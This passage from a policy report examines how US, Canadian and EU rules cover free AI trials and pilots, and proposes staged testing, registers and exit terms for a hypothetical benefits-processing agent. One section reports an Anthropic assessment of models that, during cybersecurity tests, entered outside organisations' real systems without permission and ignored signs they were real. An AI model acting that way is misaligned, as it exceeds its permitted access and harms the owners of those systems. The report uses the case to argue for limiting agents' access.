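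Products with AI added to them may also fall outside the memorandum. OMB excludes common commercial products that are widely available to the public and have substantial uses apart from their AI. A word processor that suggests text would probably be excluded, but not if people used it mainly for its AI. The specialised welfare software that turned out to rank claims would not be excluded, because it was not an everyday consumer product. But if the agency already had a contract for it, M-25-22 would usually apply only from the next renewal.

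A separate, broader security rule requires an agency to grant an authority to operate before it deploys any AI system, even a free one, as part of its information systems. That authorization concerns security, not accuracy.

### Changes since April 2025

Agencies still treated both memoranda as current policy in 2026. GSA (2026) based its March AI directive on them and repeated the exclusion for common commercial products. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), dated August, also lists both, although the posted text still has "JULY XX, 2026" as its effective date.

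The transportation department's policy applies to AI on its own information systems, regardless of price, and gives its component agencies up to six months to report AI they were already using. An employee's free account on a personal phone seems to fall outside that wording. The department also plans to delete chatbot prompts and answers automatically after seven days unless staff move them to an official record. Anyone evaluating a pilot would need to save a sample before then.

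OMB's main later addition, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies to contracts. It required agencies to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026 so that contracts for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, include terms on what the administration calls unbiased AI. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

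GSA then issued its own acquisition rule for AI, which covers new contracts and came out before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 October 2026. Both additions work through contracts, so neither gives an agency much control over a tool that an employee starts using for free.

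The Department of Homeland Security has made its internal AI rules easier to set aside. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a revised directive, in effect since September, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the officer could grant these waivers without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

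A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so in principle the chief AI officer cannot use it to avoid M-25-21's requirements. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute, thought a chief AI officer could easily write a justification that explained away any conflict. Wilkinson does not report that the department has used the power. But the same officer who can waive the department's own rules also certifies its pilots under M-25-21.

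### Local surveillance ordinances

Some US cities have ordinances that cover surveillance technology even when it is free, and these often apply to other departments as well as the police. Oakland's 2018 ordinance includes technology acquired "without the exchange of monies or consideration". San Francisco's 2019 ordinance uses almost the same words and also covers borrowing. Both cities require approval before a department accepts donated surveillance equipment.

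Rules like these would have required Denver's police to get a council vote before signing their free drone contracts. Neither ordinance originally had a general exception for pilot programs, though both let departments act without approval in emergencies.

New York City has a weaker law, the POST Act of 2020. The police must publish a policy on any new surveillance technology at least 90 days before using it and take public comments, but the city council does not vote. The law applies to any use, including a pilot. The police published a policy for the Evolv weapon scanners in March 2024 and tried them in the subway that summer. The law gave New Yorkers notice of the trial but did not require the police to plan a test of whether the scanners could find guns.

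Oakland requires more information before its council votes. The department must write an impact report covering the technology's purpose, cost, alternatives, effects on civil liberties and any known results from its use elsewhere. A citizens' privacy commission reviews the proposal before the council does. This gives the council evidence and a chance to refuse, although another city's experience cannot replace a local test.

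The ordinances also leave out much of the AI that governments use. San Francisco's definition mainly covers technology that collects or processes information that can be linked to people, such as images, sound, location and biometric data. Face search software clearly fits, but software that ranks applications for rent aid may not, because it works from forms that residents fill in.

### San Francisco's year of use before approval

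On 5 March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E. The police department can now acquire and use a new surveillance technology before sending the Board of Supervisors a proposed policy for it, as long as it sends the policy within a year. The department can keep using the technology unless the board votes to disapprove the policy.

Before Proposition E, the police could not start using a product until the board approved it. They can now keep using it unless a majority of supervisors votes to stop it, and by the time of that vote, officers may have relied on it for a year. The measure also exempted police drones from the ordinance.

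Police may write a better policy for a product after trying it, because officers who have used it know more about which data it collects and which searches they need to restrict. The year that Proposition E allows is also long enough to measure false alerts properly. But Proposition E does not require the police to measure anything during that year, so the supervisors may have no better evidence at the end of it than at the beginning.

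### Do police follow the rules?

The available evidence on compliance comes from individual cases, mostly uncovered by reporters, so it cannot show how often police break these rules. Alameda's ban on facial recognition covered free Clearview accounts, but it could not work if officers did not report their accounts.

When Portland, Oregon, approved Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for city employees in April 2026, it excluded the police bureau. Records described in *Portland police are banned from using AI* (Kaye, 2026), an investigation for the newspaper Street Roots, show that police and city technology staff held at least eight meetings between May and September about using it anyway. They acknowledged security and accuracy risks in their own records.

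The participants concluded that "Copilot at Police is feasible" and planned to "pilot, test and validate" it. They also discussed full deployment to more than 1,000 possible users and noted that the city's technology bureau planned to pay for the first full year. Mike Benner, a police spokesperson, told Kaye that the work was in a discovery phase and that the bureau wanted to know whether Copilot could save time during a staff shortage.

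The records show that staff planned a pilot, but not that they used the tool. A department can reasonably study a tool before asking the city to change its rules, and a pilot would give Portland better evidence than a Microsoft demonstration. But before the pilot had begun, staff were already discussing who would pay for a full year of use, which suggests that some of them expected it to succeed. At the time, the bureau was taking public comments on its policy for trials of new technology, while the meetings about this trial were private.

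### Separate AI reviews in cities

A city can also review AI outside procurement, as three of the seven cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues did. Such a review does not depend on price, so it can in principle catch products that a cost threshold and a surveillance ordinance would both miss, such as a free chatbot that a caseworker uses to write a risk assessment.

The value of a review depends on whether the reviewer can refuse a product, as Rebecca could, and whether employees report the free tools they use. The interviews did not measure how many tools the three cities missed.

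### Canada's line between testing and production

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems in production that make administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, or help officials make them. It excludes systems in test environments.

Before putting a system into production, a department must test it for unintended bias, complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the assessment's results. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels according to its possible effects. Higher levels require more safeguards, including outside or expert review and more human involvement in the decision.

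The directive's coverage does not depend on price, so it can include free systems. Its treatment of pilots also makes more sense than a blanket exemption. A housing office that runs ranking software on old applications is testing it, but once caseworkers use the rankings to decide which current applicants get help first, the software affects real people and should not be treated as a test, even if the office calls it a pilot.

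But the directive covers only administrative decisions by federal bodies. A police search that produces an investigative lead may not count as one, so the directive might not have applied to the free Clearview trials used by Royal Canadian Mounted Police officers, even if it had been in force when the trials began.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between providers, who supply AI systems they have developed or commissioned, and deployers, who use them. Its definition of making a system available on the market covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A company therefore cannot avoid the Act by offering a free trial, and a public authority that uses the system is a deployer even if it has paid nothing.

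The Act's strictest general duties cover high-risk systems, including many used in policing, migration and decisions about public benefits. Providers must check that these systems meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Most public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They do not have to test its accuracy themselves, so a city could still discover too late that a system performs badly on local cases.

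The EU AI Act has a procedure for testing unfinished high-risk systems in real conditions. The provider must submit a test plan to a national regulator for approval, although in some countries approval is automatic if the regulator does not answer within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. People in the test must normally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

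Police can test an AI system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. These conditions are much tighter than those in M-25-21, which sets no time limit on pilots and does not require an outside regulator to approve them.

A typical vendor pilot would not qualify for this procedure, which covers systems that are not yet on the market. Companies such as Axon and Flock usually offer pilots of products they already sell. An EU agency that tried a high-risk product already on the market would have the same duties as any other deployer, however short the trial.

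Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move that date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as policing and public benefits. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids AI systems, including free ones, that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet.

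The table compares the main rules. In it, "free use" refers only to the kinds of agencies and AI that each rule covers.

| Rule | Trigger | Is free use covered? | Are pilots exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical city cost threshold | Money | No | In effect, if free or cheap |
| M-25-21 (US federal) | Use | Yes | Yes, from the high-impact safeguards, on four conditions |
| M-25-22 (US federal) | Contract after a solicitation, or an option to renew | Usually not | No, but most free pilots fall outside it |
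| Oakland's surveillance ordinance | Acquisition or use | Yes | No general exemption |
| San Francisco's ordinance, for police since March 2024 | Acquisition or use | Yes, except for exempt technology such as drones | Police can use new technology for a year before submitting a policy |
| New York City's POST Act | Use | Yes | No, but it requires notice, not approval |
| Separate city AI reviews | Varies | Possible | Varies |
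| Canada's directive | Production | Yes | Test environments only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Supply or use | Yes | No general exemption; special rules for testing unfinished systems |

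## Acquisition rules that would keep assessment in place for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by taking actions in other software, such as opening a file, sending an email or changing a record. Suppose a company offers a county benefits office a free 90-day trial of an agent. The agent reads applications for food aid, asks applicants for missing documents and drafts refusals for caseworkers to sign. The office receives 1,200 applications a month, so about 3,600 households would apply during the trial.

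### What changes when software can act

A chatbot's bad letter harms nobody until an employee sends it, but the benefits agent sends its own emails. Suppose it overlooks the pay slips an applicant has uploaded and gives the applicant ten days to send them. The applicant, who has already sent them, ignores the email. On the eleventh day the agent drafts a refusal for missing documents. The caseworker who checks the draft finds an unanswered request in the file and signs the refusal, relying on evidence that the agent created by mistake.

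If the agent makes this mistake in 4 per cent of applications, 144 households get a needless request during the trial. If a quarter of them miss the deadline, the agent drafts 36 wrong refusals. If caseworkers catch half of those, 18 households lose food aid because of the trial.

Errors also build up from step to step. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right in about 90 per cent of cases (0.98 to the power of 5). Its vendor could truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy at every step, even though about one application in ten would contain a mistake.

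The agent needs a login to the case system, which gives it access to applicants' incomes, addresses and family details. That access lasts until somebody revokes it. The vendor can also change the underlying model after the office has tested it. An agent may also arrive as a new feature of case management software that the county bought years ago, so there is no new purchase to review.

Price is still a poor trigger for assessment. Suppose the vendor charges $2 per application after the free period, with no minimum, much like the use-based pricing in OpenAI's latest federal agreement. The county would pay $28,800 a year, well below a $50,000 cost threshold. If the office later lets the agent handle 2,000 benefit renewals a month at the same rate, the annual bill rises to $76,800 without anyone having to sign a new order.

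### Agents on offer in 2026

Real products resemble the invented one. In 2026 Anthropic and Code for America, a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, announced a pilot of Claude tools for benefits caseworkers. GovTech reports that the tools may help answer policy questions, draft communications and review eligibility documents, and that the news release did not give the pilot's length. One tool answers questions about the rules of SNAP, the main US food aid programme, and cites its sources. The caseworker still decides who is eligible, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026).

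Code for America reports that Maryland has worked with Anthropic on an agent that helps residents apply for benefits. Riverside County, California, has been developing one with two outside organisations to help caseworkers enrol people, according to Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025). These projects are examples of what agents can do for benefits offices, but they are not evidence that anyone skipped a review.

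General-purpose assistants can also act as agents once an employee connects them to email or office files. OpenAI's latest government offer waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and the company says about 23 million public workers are eligible. GSA lists a product from Perplexity, an AI search company, at $0.25 per federal agency until March 2027. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that (US)AI, a small Maryland firm, will discount pilots as well as licences until September 2028 under another GSA deal.

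Federal work on standards for agents began recently. In early 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, started a programme to help agents "function securely" and work with one another, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three areas as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) gives March and April deadlines for comments on securing agents and on a concept paper about their identity.

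Identity matters to the benefits office because its records should show whether a caseworker or the agent changed a file. But a secure, clearly identified agent could still ask for pay slips it already has, so the office would have to test for that separately.

### When a test reaches real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered outside organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release checks had not led it to expect behaviour this serious.

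The conditions were unusual because testers asked the models to carry out attacks, and the models ran without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A benefits agent is much more likely to send an unnecessary email than to break into a computer system.

Still, the tests show that the word "simulation" in instructions does not limit what software can access. If the county calls its trial a pilot but gives the agent a working email account, real applicants will get the emails. The office has to limit the agent's access through its accounts, for example by giving it a copy of the case system and an email address that delivers only to staff.

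Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, led it to three of the incidents. It found the fourth later, while preparing records for an outside investigator. It then searched about 481 million records, drawn more widely, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic could run these searches because it had kept the records. The RCMP could not have done a similar review because it could not account for most of its Clearview searches.

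### The federal contract clause

The most detailed US attempt to put AI terms into government contracts is *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a clause GSA drafted in March 2026. It would have required vendors to give agencies a way to oversee and interrupt an AI system, and to summarise an agent's intermediate steps. It would have let agencies run their own tests on the working product at any time. The draft also banned foreign AI components, stopped systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies, and required vendors to avoid "ideological dogmas".

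Tillipman (2026) argued in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that the draft responded to real gaps, including weak exit rights and too little authority to test. She objected that it put these protections into one overburdened clause with rules on sourcing and political conditions. An agency that wanted the testing rights would have had to accept the rest.

GSA's June revision dropped the ban on foreign components but added an exception for language model features that are "incidental" to a purchase. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that GSA did not define "incidental." A vendor could have argued that an agent added to a case management system was incidental.

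Industry still objected. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance duties. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major concerns, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the current text of the GSA clause, in force since October, explicitly covers agentic systems, as well as document and productivity tools in which a language model is "a material feature", if they handle government data. The clause overrides conflicting terms that a user accepts by clicking. Will reports that the government can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor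 fixed the problem.

GSA also cut most of the political language. Tillipman said "Hallelujah" of that change (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but warned that parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to government.

For agents, the vendor must supply a summary of the recorded steps, the sources the system consulted and any access by human reviewers. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on what other buyers could copy from the clause, notes that the summary covers only what the system records. The clause also states that the summary is not a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning. The summary could still help the benefits office. A supervisor might see that the agent looked in one folder, found no pay slips and emailed the applicant. The supervisor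 might then find the pay slips in another folder.

The clause would not apply to the county's free trial, because it covers GSA contracts under which the government is buying AI. The county could copy the clause's terms into a pilot agreement, but Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that contracts bind only those who sign them and are mostly enforced after the fact. A county that wants every office to test agents before using them would do better to put the basic duties in an ordinance or a standing policy, and use contracts for what it needs from the vendor.

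### Review triggered by use

The first rule would require agencies to review any AI system before it handles residents' cases, whatever it costs and whoever supplies it. M-25-21 and Oakland's surveillance ordinance already work this way. Reviews triggered by price did not catch the child protection worker's use of ChatGPT in Victoria or the free Clearview accounts.

The county should also require a review when an AI agent gets a new power to act, such as a login, access to another set of records or permission to send messages. This would cover an agent that a vendor adds to approved software, as long as the feature stays off until an administrator turns it on.

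Reviews take time, and staff avoid processes they find burdensome. Suppose county employees propose 60 AI uses a year. Full reviews at 20 hours each would take 1,200 hours, more than half of one employee's working year. If 50 are low-risk and need only a half-hour form, the total falls to 225 hours.

A rule that requires assessment based on use is also harder to enforce than a price threshold, because free tools produce no bill. Agents are a little easier to notice than chatbots, because the IT department controls logins to the case system. That control doesn't reveal an agent working through an employee's login, so the county would need to forbid this and check access logs for activity too fast to be a person's.

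### A public register of trials

With a public register of trials, Denver's council members would have learned about the police department's free drone pilot when it began. For each trial, the county would list the product, the office using it, the start and end dates, the number of people affected, what the system can do and who approved it.

In *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology*, Crump (2021) argues that disclosure is needed because people cannot challenge technology they do not know about. Tillipman wants GSA to publish the terms of its OneGov deals for their full duration, including what happens after the promotional price ends, and to require participating vendors to agree to this. A county register could include the same information.

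Registering a trial would take a clerk perhaps an hour. Police may object that an entry would help suspects avoid detection. They could withhold the location of a camera or the details of an investigation, but they seldom need to hide that a trial exists. A more serious weakness is that the register depends on offices to report their trials. The county could reduce that problem by having the IT department refuse to issue an agent's login without a register number.

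### A question, measures and a stop date

Before the trial starts, the benefits office should write down what it wants to find out, such as whether the agent shortens the wait for eligible households without increasing wrong refusals. It would then count the days to each decision, the needless requests for documents and the wrong refusals, with separate figures for applicants who need an interpreter. It would need the same figures for its current process for comparison.

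Crump proposes a formal policy for each federally funded surveillance technology that sets out when police may use it, how they will handle the data and how they will evaluate its effectiveness. Tillipman would put structured limits on pilots. California has shown that limits on size and time are practical for a free product. Its pilot of Poppy, a state-run digital assistant, had a limit of 100 users at a time for each state body and a fixed end date of 30 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy Pilot*.

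The office can ask the vendor for its own test results but should not expect much. The GovAI Coalition publishes a form for this purpose, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the form and a set of standard contract clauses as two documents critical to reforming how governments buy AI. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public employees about them.

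Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. One of the other vendors reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", so a buyer can't tell what the test contained. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset. The coalition's review mainly checks whether vendors have filled in the form, and does not verify the answers.

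The interviews help explain why. Completed sheets are often public, and some vendors treated them as advertising or worried about lawsuits and competitors. Vendors unwilling to fill in the form may disclose even less. The FactSheets were better at describing what a product is for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using them to start a conversation and adding real tests or outside evaluation. The benefits office could use the vendor's answers to decide what to test.

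An office cannot foresee everything it will learn from a trial. Police in Fort Collins probably did not expect noise from a bar district to spoil AI-written reports. The plan should therefore let staff add measures during the trial, but not lower the standard for success once they have seen the results.

### Past cases before live ones

The office can then give the agent more authority in stages, starting with none over real cases.

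| Days | Cases | What the agent can do | Who receives its messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 600 closed applications | Work in a copy of the case system | Testers |
| 31–60 | New applications | Read files and draft requests and refusals | Caseworkers comparing them with their own work |
| 61–90 | 200 new applications | Send a request after a caseworker approves it | Applicants |

Canada's directive similarly distinguishes test environments from systems in production. GSA recommends trying AI in a "sandbox", a test environment cut off from live systems, before a large purchase. Maryland has two years of funding that supports sandbox testing of AI for public benefits, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026).

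If staff take ten minutes to check each closed application, the first stage takes 100 hours and costs $4,000 at $40 an hour. By the rule of three, the sample should include at least 300 complete applications if the office wants to rule out a rate of needless requests above about 1 per cent among them. Testers should check the documents themselves because some of the office's old decisions may have been wrong.

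Closed files are an imperfect test of an agent because no applicant is there to answer its emails. A tester can see that a request was unnecessary, but not whether an applicant would have understood it or replied in time. The office can learn that only in the third stage, while the work is still limited to 200 households and a caseworker sees every message before it goes out.

The stages also use up two-thirds of the free period before any applicant hears from the agent. The office could ask the vendor to start the 90 days at the first live application. A vendor that expects its product to pass has good reason to agree, because the office would see it work before deciding whether to pay.

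### A new test after each major update

A good assessment result in March may not hold in June if the vendor has replaced the model. Under GSA's clause, a vendor must make reasonable efforts to give an agency access to a new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. If the vendor identifies a change that makes the system noticeably less accurate or weakens its safeguards, it must report the change within seven days. Zava points out that the change may already be in use by then, so the report is not advance notice.

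A vendor may not control the timing, because many companies build agents on another firm's model, and that firm decides when to retire it. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude on 30 November. A benefits agent built on that version would have had to change within 61 days, whether or not the county was ready. In such cases, the clause requires the vendor only to pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to arrange early access to the replacement.

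The office can prepare by keeping its 600 test cases, stored as securely as other case files. When the model changes, the office runs them again and checks only the cases in which the agent behaved differently. Checking 30 such cases takes five hours. Until the new version passes, the agent can go back to drafting messages that only caseworkers see. The office should not share the cases with the vendor, which could otherwise adjust the product to do well on them. The March draft gave federal agencies the right to keep their test data secret.

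Vendors object that they update online software constantly and cannot wait for every customer. This is fair for security fixes, which should go ahead at once and be tested afterwards. For other updates, the rule could apply only to changes in the model, its standing instructions or the tools it can use.

### Renewal prices and exit rights

To prevent the kind of dependence that led to HHS's no-bid award, Tillipman would require vendors to commit, before an agency accepts a promotional offer, to the price they will charge once the offer ends. She would also have agencies track how dependent they are becoming.

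The benefits office could ask for a maximum of $2 per application and $35,000 a year for two years. The yearly ceiling also turns an open-ended usage charge into a possible commitment of $70,000. Because that is above the $50,000 threshold, the office would have to hold a competition before it starts paying.

Exit rights should cover the agent's records as well as the applicants' data. The March draft required vendors to provide tools for exporting government data, including uploaded documents and conversation histories, in a form complete enough to rebuild in another system. The current clause requires permanent deletion, documented in writing, when a contract ends. The office should export the agent's log before the deletion, because a household may appeal against a refusal months after the trial, and the log may be the only evidence that the agent overlooked the household's pay slips.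 The office should also revoke the agent's login on the last day.

One team of caseworkers could keep processing applications without the agent. The office would then keep the skills it needs to stop using the product, and it would have a comparison group if it assigned applications to the teams at random.

A vendor that commits to a price two years ahead risks a rise in its computing costs, so it may set the price ceiling high or offer a shorter free period. Penalties may also be worth little in a free deal. Will reports that when an agency ends a contract because of the vendor's failure, GSA capped the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25 per cent of the order, which is 25 cents on a one-dollar order.

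### A separate decision to adopt

The agent's login should expire on day 90 unless someone outside the pilot team has approved its continued use. Denver's camera pilot and Fall River's gunshot detectors both continued after an official refusal, partly because continuing took so little effort. If a product contacts applicants or drafts denials, the county board could decide whether to approve it after reading the pilot's results.

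Crump would require all federally funded surveillance technology to be approved by local elected representatives through a public process. If Congress did not pass such a law, she would have the federal government ask leading police departments to pledge to follow the same steps. Her proposals concern surveillance, but her argument can be extended to AI agents that handle benefits claims, because a wrong refusal can harm a household as much as a wrong search.

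A board vote takes time and can be a formality, as Oakland's two-minute approval was. The office could report its results by day 80, so the board does not have to choose between a rushed vote and a gap in service. If the board needs more time, the agent could keep writing drafts for caseworkers for up to 30 more days without contacting anyone.

### Can a small county do this?

A county with one IT employee probably cannot run every stage alone. But many counties in a state use the same benefit rules, so the state could test the agent once and share the results. If 40 counties each spent 100 hours testing the agent on closed applications, the total would be 4,000 hours. A shared test of 300 hours, followed by ten hours of checks in each county, would take 700. The local checks would still matter because counties have different forms, languages and record systems.

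The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public bodies as members according to Kuehnert and colleagues, already shares guides to AI uses that other agencies are testing and keeps a registry of vendors' products. Members could share test results in the same way. A September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, which also published Crump's proposals, calls for an independent clearinghouse to accredit AI evaluators, help fund them and assign auditors to audits. Vendors could then help pay for testing without choosing who does it.

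Shared testing would need a lasting budget, since even the federal USAi platform is no longer free to agencies.

### Will vendors withdraw?

Some vendors will not offer free trials on these terms. Palantir wanted GSA to abandon its clause. But OpenAI accepted GSA's AI terms in its latest federal agreement, and most of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would distinguish good products. Vendors that volunteered for the interviews may be unusually open to scrutiny, though, and the federal government has far more bargaining power than a county.

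Counties would be in a stronger position if they all used the same terms, such as the coalition's vendor agreement, because a company would then have to negotiate them only once. They may still lose some useful products. A county should be willing to give up a product if the vendor refuses to let it test the agent on closed cases, since that test puts no applicant at risk and is a small burden on the vendor.

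### The cost of delay

Delay also harms people, because the existing process, run by people, can be slow and inaccurate. StateScoop reports that a New Jersey tool can quickly catch errors in applications that staff might otherwise take about 20 days to find and send back to the applicant. Maryland's payment error rate for food aid was 13.64 per cent in the 2024 fiscal year. Under a 2025 federal law, states with rates above 6 per cent must help pay for benefits, which could cost Maryland up to $240 million a year, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle.

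Suppose the agent in the invented county would cut each household's wait by five days. Testing it for 60 days would then delay 2,400 applications by a total of 12,000 days. With the error rates assumed earlier, using the agent at once would wrongly refuse 12 of those households. If each went without aid for 90 days before winning an appeal, that would total 1,080 days without aid.

By that count, testing adds more days without aid than it prevents. But a delay can do less harm than a wrong refusal. If the county backdates aid to the day of application, a household that waits five extra days eventually gets all of its money, while one that never appeals against a wrong refusal gets nothing. The office also cannot know that the error rate is 4 per cent until it runs the test. At 20 per cent, the agent would wrongly refuse 60 households in the same two months, and a county that had not planned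 to count errors might not find out.

The comparison is a good reason to keep tests short and to let the safer parts of a product start early. Caseworkers could use the agent from the first day to look up policy, with links to the rules so they can check its answers. It could also alert them to missing signatures, without contacting applicants. For these uses, a register entry and a weekly check of a few dozen answers might be enough. New Jersey similarly plans to run three to five pilots in the first year of a grant and roll out the most successful more widely in the second.
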